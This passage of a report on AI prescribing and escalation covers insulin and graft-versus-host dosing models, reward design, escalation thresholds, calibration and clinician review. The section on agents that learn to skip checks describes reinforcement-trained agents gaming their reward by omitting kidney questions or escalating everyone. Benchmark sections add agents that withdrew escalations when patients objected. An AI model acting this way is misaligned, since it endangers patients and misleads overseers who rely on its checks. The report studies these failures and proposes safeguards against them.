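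The system combines a "patient model" and a "policy model". The patient model uses the patient's history to predict how a dose will affect glucose at seven points in the day. The policy model is trained by trying doses on the patient model and receiving rewards. Wang and colleagues also trained the policy model to imitate doctors' doses, which keeps its doses within a familiar range but probably limits how far they can improve on the doctors' doses.

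The patient model used for practice predicted glucose with an average error of 2.13 mmol/L, which is large for a target range of 3.9 to 10.0. A patient with a predicted reading of 6.0 could easily be at the edge of low blood sugar.

The doses themselves were better than this might suggest. An expert panel set reference doses for 40 patients, and the researchers measured how far the system and 15 doctors were from them:

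| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the panel |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors with 1–3 years' experience | 1.46 units |
| Doctors with 4–7 years' experience | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Doctors with 8–20 years' experience | 0.95 units |

In a blinded comparison at another hospital, experts preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's about 65% of the time. Both tests measure agreement with experts, so neither could show that the system had found better doses than experts would choose.

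Each of the trial's 16 patients spent five days on the system. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and time below the range hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe low blood sugar.

However, the trial had no comparison group. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control and ate hospital meals, so they would probably have improved under ordinary care too. As in the Stanford trial, 16 patients are too few to rule out a substantial risk of severely low glucose. Doctors also checked the doses and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, so the trial tested the system together with a doctor. Any dangerous recommendations may have been among those the doctors did not adopt.

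The training data included no patients on steroids or insulin pumps, and none with acute illness or surgery. An agent that manages insulin at home would have patients who take steroids or skip meals.

### Preventing graft-versus-host disease with daGOAT

After a blood stem cell transplant, the donor's immune cells can attack the patient's organs. This is called graft-versus-host disease, and its severe acute form is a leading cause of death after these transplants. Ruxolitinib, which suppresses the immune system, may prevent it, but giving the drug to every patient would expose many to side effects for no benefit.

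daGOAT is a model that estimates who is at risk. In June 2026, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, called its trial, which *Nature Communications* published in 2025, the only published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing they knew of.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, explain how the model works. Each day it calculates a score for the risk of severe disease in the next two weeks:

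risk score = contribution of facts known around the transplant + contributions of all measurements from the last 14 days

A measurement's contribution depends on its value and on the number of days since the transplant, because the same blood count can mean different things at one week and at four weeks.

The model was built from the records of 584 adults at one hospital in Tianjin, of whom 16% developed severe disease. Its accuracy peaked on day 23, when a patient who later developed severe disease scored higher than one who did not about 78% of the time in internal tests. The figure was 94% in a separate group of only 65 patients. Day 23 is rather late, since a quarter of the severe cases had begun by about day 24. In the first two weeks, simpler models that used only facts known around the time of the transplant did better.

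daGOAT does not learn a dose. People wrote the dosing part as a short table, which Syfrah (2022), a site that summarises trial registrations, reproduces:

- **High risk:** 5 mg of ruxolitinib twice a day.
- **Moderate risk:** 2.5 mg twice a day.
- **Low risk:** the usual preventive treatment only.

Patients took the drug until at least day 60 and stopped after day 100. Doctors could halve or stop it if a patient's neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, fell below a set level. This division of work is sensible because the model combines many measurements, which people do badly, and it cannot order 50 mg because the table contains no such dose.

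The trial ran from January 2023 to late 2024 and enrolled 115 patients over 16 whose donors were not a full tissue match. Its main outcome was severe graft-versus-host disease within 100 days, graded by two or three physicians. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, all patients were in a single group and knew which treatment they were receiving.

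Without a control group, the natural benchmark is the 16% rate in the hospital's earlier patients. At that rate, about 18 of 115 patients would have severe cases. Even a much lower count would be hard to interpret, because some of the earlier patients were treated as long ago as 2012, and other parts of transplant care may have changed since then.

How autonomous the prescribing was depends on the physicians' veto. Two of the trial's researchers, Chen and Gale (2026), write in their commentary *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* that most physicians and patients let the AI prescribe, although they were free to change or decline its prescriptions. They do not give the number of vetoes. A survey plan from the same team, *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), defines an "AI prescription" as one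 that the system carries out automatically if the physician considers it safe, reasonable and economical. By that definition, a clinician approves each prescription before it takes effect, which is the middle step in the range from advice to independent action. The RL-DITR trial had a similar arrangement, and its system was not called autonomous.

A physician who reviews such a prescription can check whether ruxolitinib is safe for the patient but can hardly check the risk score, which draws on more than 140 changing measurements. The physician's veto is therefore a weak check on a wrong score. Chen and Gale see the difficulty of weighing so many measurements as the reason to use AI. They describe a study of breast cancer treatment in which specialists said they needed 15 facts to make a decision but relied on three or four.

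A randomised trial of 438 patients should give better evidence on whether the model and ruxolitinib together prevent severe disease (Syfrah, 2026). It is planned to start in June 2026, with main results due after December 2027. The control group gets standard prevention without ruxolitinib, so the trial cannot show whether the model adds anything, because giving the drug to everyone might work as well. Testing that would require a third group in which all patients receive the drug, or in which physicians choose who does.

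### Agents that learn to skip checks

A conversational agent also has to decide which questions to ask before it acts. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied what reinforcement learning does to this behaviour. They trained a small medical language model, MedGemma with four billion parameters, on three kinds of invented case:

- **Refill review.** The agent can ask about 12 findings, such as declining kidney function or side effects, before it approves, changes, denies or escalates a refill. The drugs are common blood pressure drugs of lisinopril's type and anti-inflammatory painkillers.
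- **Diagnosis.** The agent can ask about 18 findings in a patient with chest or abdominal pain and then chooses how urgently to treat.
- **Titration.** The agent can ask about 6 findings and then chooses no blood thinner, a reduced dose or a full dose, weighing the risk of clots against the risk of bleeding.

At the end of each case, the agent receives a score:

score = value of the final action for this patient − 0.03 × number of questions

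A correct action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81. Because the cases are artificial, the researchers could also calculate the best possible strategy.

The study compared three ways of rewarding the agent during training. The outcome-only design uses just the score above. The second design adds credit for each answer that reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. The third trains questioning and deciding separately, so that asking fewer questions cannot improve the reward for the decision. The study then tested all the agents on new cases, scoring them with the original formula.

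| Task and training | Score, all cases | Score, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refill: untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Refill: imitating good examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refill: then outcome-only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Refill: then credit for answers | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |
| Diagnosis: untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis: outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
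| Diagnosis: credit for answers | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Diagnosis: separate training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

The refill results are the most worrying for renewal agents. Training the agent to imitate good examples taught it to ask more questions, and it handled high-risk patients better. Reinforcement learning then raised its overall score but made it handle those patients worse than the untrained model did.

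The kidney question shows how this can happen. During training, the agent tries each case eight times, and the highest-scoring attempts influence its later behaviour most. If the patient's kidneys are healthy, the agent scores 0.87 when it asks about them before renewing the prescription and 0.90 when it renews at once. Asking scores much higher when the kidneys are failing, but such cases are rare, so training mostly rewards skipping the question.

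Sometimes the reward's designer has set values that make skipping a question the best strategy. If 1 patient in 20 has failing kidneys and discovering this is worth 0.5, the question is worth 0.025 on average, less than the 0.03 penalty for asking it. Changing the values would not always stop an agent from skipping useful questions. In the diagnosis task, the best possible strategy asks 3.9 questions on average, but the outcome-only agent asked 1.8. A single score at the end doesn't show which question mattered, and agents easily learn to ask less.

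Unsupported escalation can develop in a similar way. An agent that sends every patient for emergency treatment never misses an emergency. If the reward penalizes missed emergencies heavily and needless escalations lightly, the agent can score well without finding out anything about the patient. Murphy and Saenz name both omitted kidney checks and broad escalation as dangers in real systems, but do not report how often their agents showed either behavior.

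An agent in the titration task took a similar shortcut. When it received very little credit for informative answers, it stopped after one question in 93% of attempts. It still got the highest score of any agent on patients at high risk of clots (0.825, against 0.396 for the untrained model), because it treated aggressively with little information. Aggressive treatment suits those patients but endangers patients who are likely to bleed. Reporting results for high-risk patients separately is therefore useful only if evaluators include every kind of risk.

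The credit for reducing uncertainty has to be large enough to justify a useful question, but too much leads the agent to ask too many. A useful question in this task reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 on the study's scale, so the credit per unit must be at least about 0.09 (0.03 ÷ 0.33) to offset the 0.03 penalty for asking. At 0.1, the agent asked 2.7 questions, close to the best strategy's 2.8. At 0.2, it asked 4.1 and its overall score fell.

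The exact scores deserve little weight because the test sets had only seven high-risk patients for refills and two for diagnosis, the researchers ran the refill experiment once, and no clinician had validated the values assigned to each action. A larger model might behave differently, but the incentive to skip questions comes from the reward, so a more capable model could also exploit it.

A written precondition is a simpler way to guard against a known danger, such as kidney failure, than a better reward. If the rule engine blocks every lisinopril renewal that lacks a recent creatinine result, the agent gains nothing by skipping the check. Developers can then let the agent learn which optional questions to ask.

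### Learned and written policies compared

The case for the accuracy of learned policies is strongest where the dose depends on many measurements, as in transplant care. For apixaban in atrial fibrillation, the label dose depends mostly on three facts about the patient, and a model trained on past prescriptions would learn doctors' mistakes along with the rule. Insulin falls between these two cases. RL-DITR's doses were closer to experts' doses than those of less experienced doctors were, but the simple written rules in the Stanford trial also brought most patients to their target. The two trials had different patients and goals, so they do not show which approach is better.

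A learned policy can also produce a dose for almost any input, which is a disadvantage when the patient is unlike anyone in its training data. For example, a system trained without steroid patients can still produce a dose for someone on high-dose prednisone, and nothing about that dose would show that the system had no data on such patients. A written policy that denies by default would give no dose to a patient its rules don't cover. A learned policy needs a separate test of whether the patient resembles its training data, or at least a written list of the patients it may treat.

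Reviewers can read a written rule before anyone uses it and, if an error occurs, find the line that caused it. Learned policies vary in how much reviewers can inspect. daGOAT adds up separate contributions, so its developers could list the measurements that raised a patient's score. RL-DITR uses neural networks, so reviewers mostly have to test how its outputs respond to different inputs, for example by changing one laboratory result and checking whether the dose moves in a sensible direction.

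The clearest advantage of written rules is that they are easier to update. When a drug label changes, an editor can revise one line without changing the rest of the policy. Retraining a model can change doses for patients whom the new label does not affect, so developers have to test the whole policy again. They may also have no records yet of patients treated under the new advice.

An effective treatment can also make the training data misleading. Liu and colleagues could refit daGOAT in under a minute, but if ruxolitinib works, new records will include many patients with alarming measurements who took the drug and stayed well. A model refitted on those records without accounting for the drug would associate those measurements with low risk. Similar patients would then get low scores and no longer be prescribed the drug that had protected the earlier ones.

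## Deciding when a case goes to a clinician

An agent can have fixed triggers that send a case to a clinician whenever a stated condition holds, whether its doses come from written rules or a learned model. If a request sets off no trigger, someone has to estimate the risk of acting and decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Triggers that need no estimate of risk

Four kinds of trigger work without any probability:

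- The request is outside the policy, for example because the drug is not on the formulary or the dose exceeds a hard limit.
- A fact that the decision depends on is missing or too old, or two sources disagree about it.
- The patient reports a warning symptom, such as bleeding while on apixaban or a swollen face while on lisinopril.
- The patient or the pharmacist asks for a clinician.

A program can apply the formulary and the dose limits by comparing an order with the policy. A patient's request for a clinician is almost as simple to handle. Patients should get a clinician whenever they ask for one, but they should not be able to talk the agent out of an escalation.

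When the agent is missing a fact, it can sometimes ask the patient instead of a clinician. A patient can say whether she takes ibuprofen, but she probably doesn't know her potassium level. Yang and Wu (2026) point out in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* that tests of medical AI commonly count asking and deferring as the same response, "abstaining", although they lead to different next steps.

Contradictory facts are harder for some models than missing ones. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 400 invented cases. One case is a request to give potassium to a patient whose potassium was low in the morning (3.1 mmol/L) but high in a newer result (5.9). The newer result carries a note that blood cells may have burst in the sample, which can make the reading falsely high. Gemma-3-4B described the danger correctly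 and declined to act, but it did not alert anyone, and it gave its confidence as 95%. A rule that escalates when two recent results fall on opposite sides of the normal range would have sent this case to a clinician.

Warning symptoms are the hardest of the four to detect, because patients describe them in their own words. Zheng and colleagues wrote keyword detectors for symptoms, contradictions and missing information. The detectors matched all 30 phrases they were built for but none of 30 rewordings, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". They also raised false alarms. One searched for "arm" followed by "numb" and found both in "pharmacy, lot number". A method that compares meanings instead of keywords recognised nine of ten reworded symptoms, but only three of ten reworded statements that information was missing.

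It is therefore safer to ask about each important symptom directly and record a yes or no. A language model can then look for other symptoms in the rest of the conversation.

The agent should also check for warning symptoms before it asks about anything else. In another of the invented cases, a patient asks for a refill of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and then mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss. Gemma identified the signs of too much hormone but asked a further question instead of escalating. This leaves the patient without a clinician, even though asking seems cautious. Llama-3.2-3B asked a question instead of escalating in 70% of the cases that needed escalation.

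### A threshold for the remaining cases

Suppose a request sets off none of these triggers. Whether the agent should act alone depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that acting is harmful
- H, the cost of that harm
- R, the cost of a review, including the clinician's time and the delay for the patient
- m, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer misses

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is the chance of harm times its cost. If it escalates, the review always costs R, and some harmful actions still go ahead because the reviewer misses them:

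cost of acting alone = pH

cost of escalating = R + pmH

The agent should act alone only if pH is less than R + pmH, which rearranges to:

p < R ÷ (H(1 − m))

With R = 20, H = 10,000 and m = 0.2, the threshold is 20 ÷ 8,000, or 0.25%, so the agent should escalate any request with more than a 1 in 400 chance of harm. These values are illustrative and do not come from a study.

The formula extends C. K. Chow's reject rule of 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for a program that can answer yes or no, or decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the program should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Chow's rule does not account for reviewer errors, so it corresponds to the formula with m = 0.

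*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for declining varies from case to case. Dosing needs this version because delay does more harm with some drugs than with others. If a late renewal of apixaban exposes a patient to clots, R might be 200 instead of 20, and the threshold would rise to 2.5% with the other values unchanged. Raising H to reflect the danger of bleeding would lower the threshold again.

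The formula also implies that an agent should act alone more often when its reviewers are poor. If they miss 80% of harmful actions, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 1%, because the review prevents too little harm to justify the delay. A better response is to improve the review or remove the drug from the formulary, but the formula includes neither option. It also omits the harm a reviewer does by wrongly stopping a drug that the patient needs.

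A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows p. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which is impossible in practice. Small errors matter a great deal when the acceptable risk is only 0.25%. If the agent estimates the risk at 0.2% when the true risk is 1%, it acts alone at four times the acceptable risk. To show with 95% confidence that the requests an agent handles alone have a risk below 0.25%, reviewers would have to examine about 1,200 of them and find none harmful. A formulary with several very different kinds of drug would need a sample of that size for each kind.

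### What a trigger does to 10,000 requests

When unsafe requests are rare, even a good escalation trigger produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are unsafe, and the trigger has 95% sensitivity (it escalates 95% of unsafe requests) and 80% specificity (it escalates 20% of safe requests). It would escalate 95 unsafe requests and 1,980 safe ones.

The trigger escalates 95 of the 100 unsafe requests and misses the other 5. It also escalates 1,980 (20%) of the 9,900 safe requests. Clinicians therefore receive 2,075 cases, of which 95 (4.6%) are unsafe.

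The table adds the costs from the threshold example and assumes that the reviewers miss 20% of the unsafe cases they see.

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Harmful actions that go ahead | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent always acts alone | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| A clinician reviews everything | 10,000 | 20 | 400,000 |
| Trigger with 80% specificity | 2,075 | 24 | 281,500 |
| Trigger with 95% specificity | 590 | 24 | 251,800 |

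Despite its false alarms, the trigger costs less than reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. Of the 24 harmful actions that go ahead, the trigger misses 5 and the reviewers miss 19. Raising the trigger's sensitivity from 95% to 99% would prevent about three more harmful actions, whereas halving the reviewers' miss rate would prevent nine or ten.

Reviewers' miss rate probably also depends on the trigger. When more than 95% of escalated cases are harmless, clinicians may start approving them with little thought, as they do with alerts in ordering software. If they missed half of the unsafe cases instead of a fifth, more than 50 harmful actions would go ahead.

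Of the 7,925 requests that the agent handles alone, 5 are unsafe, a risk of 0.06%, well below the threshold of 0.25%. As with the insulin budget, though, this is an average, and the risk could be much higher for patients with kidney disease.

An escalation can be reasonable even if the renewal would have been harmless. Physicians in Utah found fewer than a third of their agent's escalations overly cautious. They were probably judging whether the case warranted a clinician's attention, which is a looser test than whether the renewal was unsafe.

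### Calibration and methods for deferring

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate risk or choose which cases to escalate. Each comes with some kind of guarantee that can fail in ways that matter for prescribing.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the requests it gives a 2% risk of harm, about 2% turn out to be harmful. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into ten bands by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

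A well-calibrated model can still fail to pick out the dangerous cases. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a model that puts the risk of every request at 1% is perfectly calibrated but can't show which requests to escalate. The ten bands are also too wide, because a 0.25% risk and a 5% risk fall into the same one. Calibration can also fail when the patients or the drugs change. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the reliability of language models' uncertainty depended on the clinical specialty and the type of question, so estimates could be poor for one group of drugs even if the average across a whole formulary is good.

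Selective prediction only needs a score that ranks cases from safest to riskiest. The agent handles the safest ones and escalates the rest. Developers use cases with known outcomes to plot the error rate against coverage, the share of cases the agent handles, and choose the highest coverage that keeps the error rate below a set limit. With enough test cases, they can put a statistical upper bound on the error rate among the cases the agent handles, provided future patients resemble the test patients. The method can't catch mistakes that the model makes confidently, since these rank among the safest cases.

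Conformal methods produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The developer sets aside cases with known answers, measures how poorly the model scored the right answer in each, and finds the cutoff that 95% of these measurements fall at or below. For a new case, the set includes every answer that measures at or below the cutoff. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", the agent escalates. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, as long as the new cases and the set-aside cases come from the same population.

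However, the standard guarantee offers almost no protection against rare harms. When 99% of requests are safe, a method that always returns "safe" is right 99% of the time but misses every unsafe request. Developers can require a separate guarantee for unsafe requests, for example that the method flags at least 95% of them. To get a useful result, they then need at least 19 known unsafe cases, which means reviewing about 1,900 requests if 1% are unsafe.

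Learning to defer also takes account of how well the clinicians perform. The system trains on records of clinicians' decisions and learns which cases they get right more often than the model does. In the threshold formula, it estimates m separately for each case. This is attractive where specialists are scarce. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), for example, develops a system that recommends antiseizure drugs and decides which cases to leave for a specialist. Researchers have proved that, for some training methods, the division of cases between model and clinicians approaches the best possible one as the data grow. That result no longer applies if the clinicians change, for instance because new staff arrive or a longer queue leads them to check less carefully.

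All four methods are weakest when patients differ from those in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when a model trained without steroid patients is used for someone on prednisone. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself, as when a patient has a high risk of clots and has also bled recently. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric. The guarantees cover aleatoric uncertainty reasonably well, but they leave out much of the epistemic kind because they assume that new patients resemble earlier ones. A fixed trigger that escalates every patient on steroids does not depend on that assumption.

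### How well stated confidence tracks errors

The simplest way to estimate p with a language model is to ask the model how confident it is. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, did this with 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced each right answer with "insufficient information" and repeated the test.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Average confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with confidence of 80% or more, right answer removed |
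| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions but rarely abstained when it should have. When the right answer was removed, it answered about 81% of the questions wrongly, but its average confidence fell to 69%, and it gave a wrong answer with high confidence to only 18.6% of them. A separate program that escalated every answer below 80% confidence would therefore have stopped most of these errors. It would also have stopped many correct answers to the original questions, where GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%.

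Removing the right answer only partly simulates missing data, because the question still includes all its clinical details and a test-taker might reasonably pick the closest remaining option. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and the other models are older.

When Tahermazandarani and colleagues warned GPT-5 in the prompt that the information might be insufficient and told it to answer cautiously, its average confidence fell by only about one percentage point.

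Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, also removed the right answers from medical questions and found that models mostly kept answering, despite having an explicit option to abstain. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that even highly accurate models often failed to abstain. An explicit option to abstain consistently helped, while larger models and more advanced prompts brought little improvement. An agent's listed actions should therefore include escalation, although listing it will not be enough to make the agent escalate as often as it should.

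An agent that reads photographs of pill bottles may have the same problem. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested three families of models on questions about medical images. Every model was overconfident, and larger versions were no less so.

The study by Zheng and colleagues is closer to an agent's task because the models had to choose actions. The models' average stated confidence was between 83% and 95% and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. When a wrong decision was compared with a right one, the wrong one had lower confidence 48% to 77% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The best confidence cutoff the researchers found for escalation didn't change any model's decisions.

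Zheng et al. and Tahermazandarani et al. both measured calibration in ten broad bands, so their figures cannot show whether a model distinguishes a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, which a threshold of 0.25% requires. For now, stated confidence is best used as an additional reason to escalate when it is low. It should never be able to cancel a fixed trigger.

### Missed escalation and over-escalation in tests

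In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested how agents handle patients' requests, including those for refills. Ten models each held 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. The agents had 15 tools, including one for requesting a refill. Two AI judges scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, with 3 as the pass mark. One was triage, which covers whether the agent asked enough questions and recommended the right level of care.

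Almost every agent did what the patient asked, with pass rates for task completion between 93% and 100%. Pass rates ranged from 56% to 99% for clinical safety and from 32% to 88% for triage. The same model could score very differently on safety and triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, passed 94% of conversations on safety and 36% on triage.

Even weak agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The agents did worst on requests that looked administrative. When a patient with several conditions and medications asked for a refill, the agent would process it without asking any clinical questions. Triage scores also fell when simulated patients were terse, stoic or sceptical and volunteered little. Some of the weakest agents escalated correctly but withdrew the escalation when the patient objected.

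These failures strongly support asking screening questions before every renewal, whatever the patient says first. Vatanparvar and colleagues took a similar approach, writing clinical screening and safety principles into the software around a model. Pass rates rose to nearly 99% on all six qualities without any change to the model.

An agent could fail triage for skipping questions about a patient who turned out to be fine, so the triage pass rates do not show how often agents missed a needed escalation. The benchmark also does not report over-escalation separately. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, and the judges gave triage scores about half a point lower than clinicians did. The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the two highest-scoring agents, so they may have favoured their own style.

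Zheng and colleagues measured both kinds of error directly. With instructions to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information, their five models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. Qwen3.5-9B missed the fewest, at 32%, although it chose an acceptable action in 97% of cases when the information was complete and consistent. The instructions raised Gemma's missed escalations from 36% to 48%, because it asked questions in cases that it had escalated without them.

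The researchers then added a program that could override the model when the keyword detectors found a symptom, a contradiction or a gap. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, and the system escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that did not need it. A version that ignored the model's confidence did at least as well. These results are optimistic because the keywords came from someone who knew the cases, and the detectors failed when the wording changed. One researcher also decided which cases needed escalation, and no clinician reviewed those decisions.

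Larger and newer models differ greatly in when they escalate. Yang and Wu gave Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra the same 200 patient descriptions, with between a quarter and all of the evidence visible. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. At least two of the three disagreed on 137 of the 200 descriptions. When all the evidence was visible, Qwen still asked for more information in half of the cases, while Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92%. The task was diagnosis, but the result suggests that an operator who replaces the model in a prescribing agent has to measure both error rates again, even if the instructions stay the same.

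Asking for more information did not always help Qwen either. It made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving a fact it had chosen and in 57% after receiving a random one, though this difference could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate with the chosen facts (65% correct, against 67% with random ones). An agent may be more likely to proceed simply because it has asked a question.

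The best evidence from real patients is in *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that sorts readings from home blood pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales. The agent looks up each patient's records and decides how soon someone should respond. The researchers compared it with two rule-based systems on past readings, using the majority view of three clinicians as the standard. The table covers 467 readings, of which 104 needed action within a day.

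| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limits for everyone | 98.1% | 59.2% |
| AI agent | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Limits based on the patient's last 30 days | 18.3% | 93.9% |

The personalised limits did badly because they treated long-standing abnormal readings as normal for the patient. The rule that compares each creatinine result with the previous one has a similar weakness.

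About 64% of the agent's alerts were correct in a study where 22% of readings needed action. If only 1% needed action, about 6% of its alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. When the agent assessed 100 readings five times each, its urgency rating varied for 17 of them, so whether a borderline case reaches a clinician may depend on chance.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other, and any two chose the same level of urgency only 60% of the time. When the researchers judged each clinician against two colleagues, the clinicians caught 69.5% of the readings that needed action and the agent caught 90.9%. The researchers work for the company that makes the agent, and the clinicians saw a prepared summary, while the agent could search the full record. Even so, an agent that misses 10% of escalations may miss fewer than some human reviewers do.

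Companies also report escalation figures from live use. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that Polaris 4, which talks with patients by phone, escalated 0.77% of calls, down from 3.40% for the previous version. Its escalation error rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%. These numbers look small because few calls need escalation. If all the errors were missed escalations and every escalation made was necessary, Polaris 4 would have missed about 8% of the calls that needed escalation. Evaluators should therefore report misses as a share of the cases that needed a clinician.

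### Who should set the threshold

Existing thresholds can be 100 or more times the 0.25% in the worked example. Zheng and colleagues gave a model one point for each correct decision and deducted one for a needless escalation and five for a missed one. Under that scoring, escalating raises the expected score only when the chance that a case needs it exceeds 25%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a glucose management system that escalates when its safety checker's confidence in a recommendation falls below 0.7. If that confidence were a calibrated probability of being safe, the system would accept up to a 30% risk that a recommendation is unsafe. The scoring concerned test cases of many kinds and the safety checker's score may not be a probability, so neither number necessarily reflects the risk of a harmful prescription that its designers would accept. But a developer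 who copies a round number such as 0.7 has still chosen values for R and H without stating them.

Those values are moral and practical judgements. Setting H at 10,000 and R at 20 treats one harmful renewal as equal to 500 reviews and the delays they cause. Patients suffer the harm and the delay, while the health system pays for the clinician's time. A company selling the agent saves money when the agent escalates less, although fear of lawsuits may lead the company to make it escalate more.

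In LaRocco and colleagues' survey, only 5.3% of prescribers would give AI companies primary responsibility for the threshold. Some kind of organisation-level body, such as a regulator or an independent clinical board, was the choice of 59.5%, though no single option won a majority. Zheng and colleagues think the clinical team in charge should set the costs.

It makes sense to divide the work by who has the relevant knowledge. A clinical board, preferably with patients on it, can set H and R for each group of drugs. The developer must provide evidence for its estimates of p, and the health system can measure how many harmful actions its reviewers miss. A regulator could set a maximum risk that no local board may exceed.

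When the queue of escalated cases grows, the quickest way to shorten it is to raise the threshold. The formula partly supports this, since longer delays increase R, but a higher threshold also lets more harmful prescriptions go out without review. Changing the threshold should therefore require the same approval as changing a dose limit, and the board should decide in advance what happens when clinicians can't keep up.

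## What the reviewing clinician sees and catches

How much harm a clinician can prevent depends on when a case reaches them. A health system can have clinicians approve an order before it goes out, give them a limited time to veto it, or have them review every order or audit a sample afterwards.

| Arrangement | Errors it can still prevent | Errors it lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before the order | Any error the clinician notices, before the first tablet | None by design, but patients may run out while they wait |
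| Veto within a time window | The same errors, if the clinician looks in time | Errors in cases that nobody opened |
| Review of every order afterwards | Harm that builds up over weeks, such as rising potassium | Harm from the first doses, such as an allergic reaction |
| Audit of a sample | Repeats of the same error in later patients | Most errors in individual patients |

Approval and veto differ mainly when the clinician is busy. If a clinician reviews only 80 of the day's 100 cases, the other 20 patients wait under an approval rule, while under a 24-hour veto their orders go to the pharmacy unread. A veto therefore suits drugs for which a gap in treatment is more dangerous than an unreviewed order. It does not suit escalated cases, because the agent has already found a reason not to act alone.

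An audit is poor at finding rare errors. In the previous section's example, the agent handled 7,925 requests alone, and 5 of them were unsafe. A random 5% sample would include about 400 requests and have a 23% chance of containing any of the 5. The same sample would easily reveal a systematic fault. If a missing interaction rule affected 1 request in 50, about eight of the sampled requests would be affected.

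### What to hand over

Clinicians already have a format for passing a patient to a colleague, called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, cite evidence that its routine use improves patient safety. An agent's handover can follow roughly the same order. For the 81-year-old apixaban patient with no creatinine result, it might read:

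| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Request | Renew apixaban 5 mg twice daily for 30 days. Tablets run out in 4 days. |
| Facts | Atrial fibrillation (clinic record, 5 months ago). Weight 72 kg (clinic, 2 months ago). Creatinine: none on file. No bleeding, no aspirin, no planned procedures (patient, today). |
| Reason for escalation | Policy line 5: the dose depends on a missing fact. It is 5 mg if creatinine is below 1.5 mg/dL, otherwise 2.5 mg. |
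| Options | Order a blood test and authorise a short supply; find a result elsewhere; call the patient; stop the drug and arrange an alternative. |

The dates let the clinician spot an old result without opening the chart. Stating the reason for escalation also saves time, but it may focus the clinician on creatinine when the real problem is something else. The handover should also link to the patient's own words, because the agent may have recorded an answer wrongly. The ten doctors who helped Google design a review screen for Vedadi and colleagues' study asked for the original conversation as well as the summary.

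The reviewer's options need to match what clinicians do. Google's screen let the reviewer message the patient or request a follow-up consultation, and reviewers later said they wanted more ways to escalate care and contact the patient. The Decision2Care agent in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* chooses from a predefined set of options, and the clinician can approve, modify or reject the order it proposes. Nobody has measured how much clinician time that review takes.

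### While the patient waits

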